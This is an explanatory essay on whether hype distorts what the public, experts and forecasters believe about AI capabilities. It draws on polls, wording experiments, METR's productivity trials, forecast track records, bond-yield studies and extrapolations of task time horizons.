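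How good AI medical advice is depends on who is using the AI. Researchers at Oxford tested chatbots from 2024 in a trial with about 1,300 people. Given a written case, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When ordinary people described the same case to them in their own words, those people identified a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. Newer models may do much better, but even if a model can match a doctor on written cases, people who believe AI gives worse medical advice than a doctor could still be right about the typical conversation.

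The Gallup results changed strikingly little. In May 2023, the best public model was GPT-4. In May 2026, the month of the second survey, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős. The biggest shift Gallup reported over those three years was seven points. The question misses some changes of mind, since someone who thought AI was far worse than a doctor in 2023 and slightly worse in 2026 would have given the same answer twice. But the figures fit a public that is slow to update better than one that believes the claims made at every product launch.

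### The public and Anthropic's staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions. Among other things, it asked when AI would be able to match a skilled expert at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences between the two groups' expectations. The figures for average working time come from a detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

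| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

The second and third rows cover only American adults with jobs, and the last covers only those who use AI at work.

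According to the Korean summary, the public and Anthropic's staff largely agreed about what AI can do now. If the staff are right, so is the public, at least on average and for these eight tasks. That would be evidence against the idea that hype has made people badly overrate today's AI. The staff might be overrating AI too, since they gain if people believe in Anthropic's products, but they also use the models every day and would notice many of the failures.

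The public expects much less from AI by 2030 than the staff do, so most people haven't simply adopted the forecasts of leading developers. They may have discounted those forecasts or never heard them. It is harder to tell whether 39% is too high, because no one knows what the figure would have been without years of promotion, or whether the discovery will come.

The survey has some weaknesses. Anthropic hired the polling company Morning Consult, whose online panel is made up of people who signed themselves up. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages. If 15% answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, only about 33% of everyone asked expected such a discovery by 2030. The staff survey had no "don't know" option, though employees could skip questions.

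Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. With samples this large, the five-point rise is probably not due to chance. Repeat surveys like this could help test the effect of promotion if researchers also recorded which announcements each person had seen between surveys.

### Polls about feelings

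Americans' feelings about AI are mostly negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five random-sample polls, and negative views outnumber positive ones in all of them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

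*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February. Forty percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. Sixty-three percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% similarly answered "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll in October.

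None of this shows how capable people think AI is. Someone may dislike AI because they think it makes things up, which suggests they doubt its abilities, or because they think it is about to take their job, which suggests they don't. Gallup's surveys show that feelings about AI are only loosely connected to beliefs about its capabilities. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, while the share who thought it drove worse than people fell by seven points.

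Still, people who worry about how fast AI is advancing probably don't think it has stopped. A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, which Roser cites, found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That concern is hard to reconcile with believing that AI is only clever autocomplete and always will be, though people can be "somewhat concerned" about things they consider very unlikely.

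Polls about investment are also ambiguous. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% about the right amount and 4% too little. People could answer "too much" because they think AI doesn't work, because it works so well that it frightens them, or because they would rather companies spent the money on wages. The question mostly measures views on how companies should spend, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks AI can do.

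In March 2026 Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans whether AI had lived up to the capabilities they had heard it would have. According to Scripps News' *More than half of Americans are 'getting tired of hearing' about AI*, 30% thought it had done so completely, 48% partly, 17% not yet but possibly soon, and 6% thought it never would. About seven in ten therefore saw at least some gap between the promises and the results, which suggests that people notice exaggeration and don't just absorb it.

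This poll deserves less weight than the others. Talker Research commissioned the poll itself and ran it online over four days. In the same poll, 40% saw AI positively and 30% negatively, while all five polls in Roser's comparison found the opposite balance, so Talker's respondents may have liked AI more than most Americans do. Roser left out polls whose respondents sign themselves up, because they can be very inaccurate. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample the same question. Talker also didn't ask respondents who had made the promises, so those who answered "partly" could have been thinking of a developer's advertisement, a film or an enthusiastic relative.

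### Experts and other countries

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. In 2024 Pew surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published on AI. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that the experts were especially optimistic about medicine, education and the economy. According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the public. For schools the figures were 61% and 24%.

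If promotion were the main influence on public opinion, the gap between AI experts and the public should be smaller, since the public sees the same advertisements and headlines. Critics of hype could argue that experts are the most likely to have talked themselves into optimism, because their careers and often their shares depend on AI, and that may be partly true. The comparison can't show whether experts or the public are right, because whether AI improves medical care depends on prices, laws and doctors as well as on what AI can do.

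Opinions of AI also vary a lot between countries. Stanford HAI covers more than 30 countries and finds very high optimism in Indonesia and China, while Japan is consistently among the least enthusiastic. Many of the same American companies sell their chatbots in Indonesia and Japan, so their marketing alone is unlikely to explain the difference, though local media and governments may promote AI differently. These figures measure trust, excitement and nervousness, so they don't show whether Indonesians rate AI's abilities more highly than Japanese people do.

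### Experiments on how people describe AI

Polls can't show what causes a belief, so researchers need experiments. Critics of hype often object to language that makes AI sound human, such as "thinks" and "decides", because they expect it to make people overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that expectation in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

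Hou and colleagues took published articles about AI and produced two versions of each with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other replaced this phrase with "the mechanisms behind them". They recruited people online and had each person read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems like those on Netflix. Participants answered questions before and after reading. Excluding those who did badly on a comprehension test left 815 people in the whole study.

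The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of AI, and whether it will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. They used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. With both kinds of AI combined, the data favoured "no effect" on 12 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

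The belief about teachers is one of the few outcomes that concern capability. Among people who read about language models, there was weak evidence that human-like wording changed this belief. But with 13 outcomes, one weak result could easily be due to chance.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Their opinions of AI's effect on society became much more negative (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), and they became less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, so even a small change can have a huge one if nearly everyone makes it. On a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, the Bayes factor was about 7 in favour of no change.

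One reading session changed how people felt about AI without clearly changing what they thought it would be able to do. The danger articles provide weaker evidence than the comparison of wordings, because Hou and colleagues measured only the change from before reading to after. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

This counts against the complaint about "glosslighting", the use of everyday words such as "reasoning" in a technical sense, if the complaint is that a few such words quickly mislead readers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the words could still have an effect after years of repetition, and that their participants weren't typical of the public in age or education. They also chose neutral articles and kept the content the same, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a false claim in plain language, such as a company's false announcement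 that its AI completes 95% of orders unaided.

Exaggerated content probably has a bigger effect than exaggerated wording. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In 2019 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published three trials, each with 300 people, in which participants read a news story about a drug study. Some stories had "spin", which made the drug look more beneficial than the evidence justified. Readers of those stories rated the drug's chance of helping patients about two points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than other readers did. AI could be different, because people can try a chatbot themselves but can't easily test a cancer drug. However, they can't easily test an unreleased model or a robot in a promotional video either.

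*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of an audience at Harvard before and after a discussion of whether AI could wipe out humanity. According to the paper, there is little research on how audiences change their minds about this after hearing structured arguments. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and the survey questions were about risk rather than AI's present abilities.

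Chatbots might also promote AI. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 were much more optimistic than people about the creation of human-level AI. The researchers suggest that this could slowly shift public opinion, but their comparison doesn't show that it has.

There is also little evidence on whether corrections work for claims about AI. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 experiments on other kinds of misinformation and found that a small part of a false claim's effect usually remains after a correction. Corrections can also make people rely less on honest information. After the SEC exposed paid articles about shares, retail investors traded less on honest articles too.

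### The missing experiment

No known study links investment newsletters or stock promotions to what people believe AI can do. Researchers have shown that promotion can make people trade and can move the prices of small stocks, but trading a stock is different from holding a belief about the technology. For AI promoters, the second premise of the complaint about hype, that claims shape beliefs, therefore rests mostly on evidence from other subjects.

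To find out whether promotion changes what people believe about AI, researchers would have to decide at random who sees it. Subscribers to an AI stock newsletter probably think more highly of AI than their neighbours do, but that may be why they subscribed, so comparing them with non-subscribers wouldn't show whether the newsletter changed their beliefs.

Researchers could show one group Eric Fry's "Project Omega" video, a second group a documentary of the same length about something else, and a third group a demonstration of what current models can do. Everyone would then judge whether AI could complete ten specific tasks, half of which it can do, and would answer again a month later. Comparing the answers with AI's test results on those tasks from the same week would show whether the video made people's beliefs less accurate or only made people more enthusiastic. If 40% of people normally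 think AI can do a task, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change. A large polling company could run a study of that size.

If Americans underrate AI on several tasks, as they seem to for driving, the video's exaggerated claims could make some viewers' beliefs more accurate, though for a bad reason. The third group would show whether honest information corrects those beliefs better.

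### Other things that could shape beliefs

People may form their beliefs about AI from using it rather than from promotion. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024, and that about a quarter used them daily. These people can see for themselves much of what AI does well and badly. The public hasn't grown fonder of AI as use has risen. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but 47% of those under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

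Experience can also mislead people. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* cites a finding that people who see an AI's weaknesses early on later underestimate it. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and quit after catching it inventing a court case may still judge AI by that experience. The 51% of adults who don't use chatbots presumably include some people like this.

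News coverage reaches nearly everyone, including people who have never used AI. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how different public channels portray language models in health care, warns that unbalanced accounts of the models' abilities and limits may lead to hype. The influence of news coverage is hard to separate from that of promotion because journalists often get their claims from companies, sometimes at second hand, as with UUNet's figure for the growth of internet traffic.

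The effect of films is even harder to study because almost everyone has seen a film with an intelligent machine in it, which leaves researchers no unexposed group for comparison. Films may help explain why people who have never read an AI company's announcement expect AI to become powerful and dangerous.

Politics seems to matter less, at least for now. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and about one in ten in both parties were more excited than concerned. The seven-point gap is small for American politics, but it could grow if the parties take opposite sides on AI. People might then judge what AI can do by who is praising it.

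### Misjudging one's own gains

People can also overrate AI because they misjudge how much it helps them. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task.

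| Who | Change in time taken when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' prediction | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' prediction | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought afterward that it had taken 80. Doing the work barely changed their minds. The experts' estimates were even less accurate, although they had detailed information about the study.

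This is one of the few studies that measured both a belief and the truth, and it found clear overestimation. But it can't show whether promotion was responsible, because nobody asked the developers why they expected to be faster. They might have expected it because of what they had read about AI coding tools, or because typing less feels faster. The sample was also small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one.

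Later models probably did help. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no speed-up. METR (2026) believes these figures understate the benefit, because the people who gain most from AI increasingly refuse to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. METR calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much faster developers had become, but thinks they were probably faster than in early 2025.

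Anyone who still quotes the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's AI is therefore making the opposite mistake from the developers.

Self-reported gains have kept growing. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, who thought that AI made them about three times as fast. They thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The gap makes sense because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive but unnecessary dashboard. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating.

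Some of the extra work AI creates falls on people other than the user, which may be one reason users overrate it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual developers kept producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. A developer who finishes early may never see how long a colleague spends checking the result.

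METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. They may do different work from the others, or they may have given too much weight to METR's earlier findings. METR leans slightly towards the view that knowing about those findings made the staff's estimates more accurate.

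## What hype does to forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters use employees' survey answers as data, so employees who overrate how much AI helps them can mislead forecasters. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) replied that the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was low, so flawed company figures don't always make AI look more advanced.

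### Four ways hype can enter a forecast

Forecasters who extrapolate a company's own figures also extrapolate any exaggeration in them. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Nobody has shown that the 26% is wrong, but Anthropic decided what counts as leading and did the counting. Even an accurate company figure can mislead forecasters if it measures the wrong thing. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's reported rise in code output to estimate how much faster its researchers were working,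 and noted that some colleagues disagreed with the assumptions. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding would only double the pace of research, however much code the company reports.

Some forecasters have a financial stake in AI progress. In one 2025 round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 57 of the 277 experts were industry professionals, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A financial interest can also favor forecasts of slower progress. The company Good Judgment sells predictions by "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and would probably lose business if AI replaced these forecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company objected to describing superforecasters as "bullish" about AI's chances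 of beating them.

People also read market prices as predictions. In "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond yields had fallen around the release of major AI models. The answer in a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2025) was "No". In the latest version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi still find falling yields but suggest that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

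A company can settle a forecasting question by announcing the answer. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) it said it had met the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

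In November, OpenAI published more detailed measurements in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. The two announcements are compatible, because an intern has a supervisor and doesn't always succeed. But if a forecasting contest had relied on OpenAI's announcement to settle the question, someone who answered "no" because they had in mind an intern that could work alone for three days would have been marked wrong. A question that names an outside test in advance avoids this problem.

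### Have forecasts been too high?

Among well-known forecasts of how AI would perform on capability tests, more have turned out too low than too high. If hype had inflated forecasts of AI progress, most of them should have been too high.

| Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, AI researchers | AI folds laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022 | Not yet |
| 2016, AI researchers | AI routinely proves theorems fit for top mathematics journals by about 2059 | 2026 |
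| 2022, superforecasters | 2.3% chance of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | July 2025 |
| 2025, the *AI 2027* scenario | 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| 2025, expert panel | 60% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 2026 |

The 2016 forecasts are medians from Katja Grace and colleagues' survey of 352 researchers. They were roughly right to expect rapid progress in some areas, but misjudged which ones. If the researchers had simply believed the industry's publicity, they would probably have been too optimistic about mathematics as well as laundry.

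Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would outperform people at every task. The median answer was 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The review raises the possibility that the shift continues an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 answer fits that habit, but the earlier one put the date 45 years away. Researchers also do not change their minds easily. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a panel of 49 researchers gave similar answers about human-level AI when surveyed again three years later.

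The best evidence about independent forecasters comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts of the 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, with outcomes by mid-2025. Three questions were about how well AI would do on benchmarks covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and long texts, and a fourth was about Olympiad gold. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

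The two groups did about equally well over 38 questions on all subjects, so superforecasters weren't worse in general. They may have done badly on AI because they expected things to change slowly, which is a good rule for most subjects.

Experts on the 2025 panel were cautious too. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the median forecast of 60% by 2040 for a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same every year, that implies about 6% a year, or 7% to 8% by the end of 2026. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. This counts against the idea that hype had inflated the experts' forecasts, though one surprise doesn't show that they were badly calibrated, because events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen.

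Some forecasts have been too high. In August 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that coding scores were already well below the path in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, but he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual.

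There is almost no record of how accurate the public's forecasts have been, because pollsters have rarely asked for predictions about dates that have now passed. LEAP also put the Millennium question to 1,022 members of the public, and repeated surveys of this kind could eventually provide such a record.

Most of these questions so far have also been about tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Their results therefore don't show that forecasts of jobs or economic growth are too low as well.

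### Did people discount the companies too much?

Ignoring hype can't explain most of the low forecasts. In 2022, companies had made few bold claims about Olympiad mathematics for forecasters to ignore. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, used independent measurements in early 2026 and still got her forecast wrong.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best model's horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) then raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours. The earlier guess was too low because it relied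 on an old trend just as progress was speeding up.

Anthropic's own research is the strongest case for blaming forecasting errors on the discounting of AI companies' claims. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up that research. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people hadn't expected the result, because the laboratories had been saying much the same thing and Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier.

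Many outsiders probably discounted these statements too heavily. Their doubt was reasonable, because METR's earlier trial had found that developers thought AI made them faster when it made them slower. But the new estimate isn't precise enough to prove them wrong. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Greenblatt's upper figure is close to 1.4.

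According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rivals. Readers have to trust METR's description of the redacted evidence. This is still better than having only Anthropic's word, because METR drew its own conclusions and disclosed where they depended on redacted material.

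METR also thinks that Anthropic may have underestimated its models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anyone who adjusted Anthropic's assessment downwards to correct for exaggeration would have moved further from METR's view.

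### Forecasters with and without industry ties

Few studies compare forecasters by financial interest. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers. However, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts predicted much slower progress than laboratory leaders did when they warned of imminent superintelligence. Working in industry seems to matter less than leading a frontier developer, though perhaps few of the panel's industry professionals had much to gain from predicting faster progress.

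Anthropic's employees also expected far more AI progress by 2030 than the American public did. That could be because the value of their shares depends on it, because they have used models that outsiders haven't, or because people who expect rapid progress apply for jobs at Anthropic. A better test would compare employees with the same inside knowledge but different amounts of money at stake, or survey the same people before and after they sell their shares. No published study seems to have done this.

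### What interest rates can reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed inferring investors' expectations about AI from interest rates rather than from AI share prices. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and those who expect it to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Both beliefs should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

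A simplified version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (dislike of uneven consumption × expected growth)

Suppose impatience is 1%, the yearly risk of extinction is zero, expected growth is 2% and the multiplier is 1. The rate is then 3%. If people came to expect 10% growth, the rate would rise to 11%. If expected growth stayed at 2% but people came to believe the yearly risk of extinction was 5%, the rate would rise to 8%.

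Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were far below that. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within that time or markets are badly underestimating it. This argument has a big advantage over one based on share prices, because a bubble in AI companies wouldn't directly raise the return on government bonds.

However, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If AI is about to produce a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, people may want to save for it, which would push interest rates down. Uncertainty can have the same effect, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save just in case.

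*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason why interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI. If people's share of future AI labour depends on their wealth when it arrives, they will compete to build wealth before then. In Maresca's model, this can push one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. If the model is right, low interest rates are even stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon.

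A more basic objection is that investors may not have thought much about AI. Someone who disagrees with the market can bet that rates will rise, but may have to wait years for the bet to pay off, and couldn't collect if AI caused human extinction. Low rates are therefore decent evidence of what most investors expected, but weaker evidence about AI itself, because most investors know less about it than the people whose forecasts they are supposed to correct.

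### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in interest rates rather than their level. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

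Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with random dates from the same year. They also controlled for economic news and checked that the result did not depend on any one, two or three releases. Then they divided the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around it. The fall in yields was concentrated around the good-news releases and was statistically significant only for them.

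Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies that they should have risen. On the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for good news about AI to make people expect less growth, but a capable and well-behaved model could perhaps make them less afraid of extinction.

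Yields could fall for other reasons even as investors become more optimistic about AI. The gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe assets. AI could also raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, as Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which suggests that investors care about who will profit.

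Andrews and Farboodi don't claim to know which explanation is right. Their results make it hard to believe that bond investors ignore AI, but Marginal Revolution's "No" was much too confident. AI releases are also marketing events, so investors may have reacted to the publicity. Yields stayed down for weeks, which makes brief excitement a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a lasting false belief.

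### Two forecasts argued from results

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is how quickly AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem.

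Patel argues that AI research should suit these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts, which AI has shown little ability to invent. AI companies mostly want to know which training recipes work, and they can find out by trying many. A persistent system that knows every neighbouring field could therefore make rapid progress by combining existing ideas. For example, Patel says people could have put together the transformer, the design behind modern language models, about two years earlier.

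Patel's forecast relies more on results than on announcements. Patel accepts the proofs while describing them as "side quests" to "hype up future model releases", which is a sensible way to treat a company's motive when outsiders can check its work. The essay also cites companies' internal figures, such as OpenAI's heaviest users going from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day in coding agent use. Those dollar amounts measure how much computing they used, not how much research they got from it.

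Financial interests don't easily explain why Patel's estimate changed. Patel's podcast carries advertising, including from companies that sell to AI developers, and bold forecasts attract listeners, but much the same was true when Patel gave the longer estimate. A better objection is that good research also takes judgement about what to try. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested some tasks of this sort in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

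Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power, so that ten years of progress fits into perhaps six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening within three years at 10% to 20% in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

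Erdil has long doubted that intelligence alone is enough. The 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* draws a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance as well as more horsepower. By the same reasoning, AI research could run short of experiments or data however clever the researchers are. But judging by the interview's title, Erdil's estimate has also come closer, and the remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo is about how to read the same evidence.

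In this debate, the employee of a frontier developer forecasts slower progress than the member of an outside research group. A listener who expected the developer's employee to give the faster forecast would have guessed wrong, though two people can't settle whether industry ties bias forecasts. Outsiders can soon check some of Erdil's predictions. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

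### One forecast made twice

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI, working without help, will have at least a 50% chance of finishing a well-defined research task that takes a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours.

OpenAI said its research intern could do tasks of a few days by September 2026, and it says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A forecaster who relies on these statements could reason that an automated researcher should manage a month-long task, and so predict that AI will do month-long tasks by March 2028. If "a few days" means 24 working hours, the length of task AI can do would have to double about every six and a half months between those dates.

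A forecaster who relies on independent tests could start with the 12-hour horizon that METR measured in February 2026. Reaching 160 hours from there takes about 3.7 doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, AI would reach 160 hours in May 2027. At METR's older estimate of one every seven months, reported in *METR Time Horizons*, it would do so in April 2028.

The company's date is ten months later than the one from METR's recent trend, whereas hype would be expected to make it earlier. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real research. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, so their time horizon on that work was probably about three hours. Starting from three hours in October 2026 gives much later dates.

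| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests: 12 hours, February 2026 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| OpenAI's own research tasks: 3 hours, October 2026 | September 2028 | February 2030 |

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam considers objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Either would narrow the gap, but they probably wouldn't close it because it is so large.

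Basing the forecast on company statements risks treating a target as a prediction. OpenAI can also decide what counts as an automated researcher, as it did with the intern, so it could announce success in March 2028 with a system that still can't do a month's work alone. If three hours is the right starting point, reaching 160 hours by then would require a doubling about every three months, faster than METR's trend.

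The forecast from independent tests may look more precise than it is. METR's 12-hour figure had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range alone moves the forecast date from October 2027 at the low end to July 2026, which has already passed, at the high end. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months at four months per doubling.

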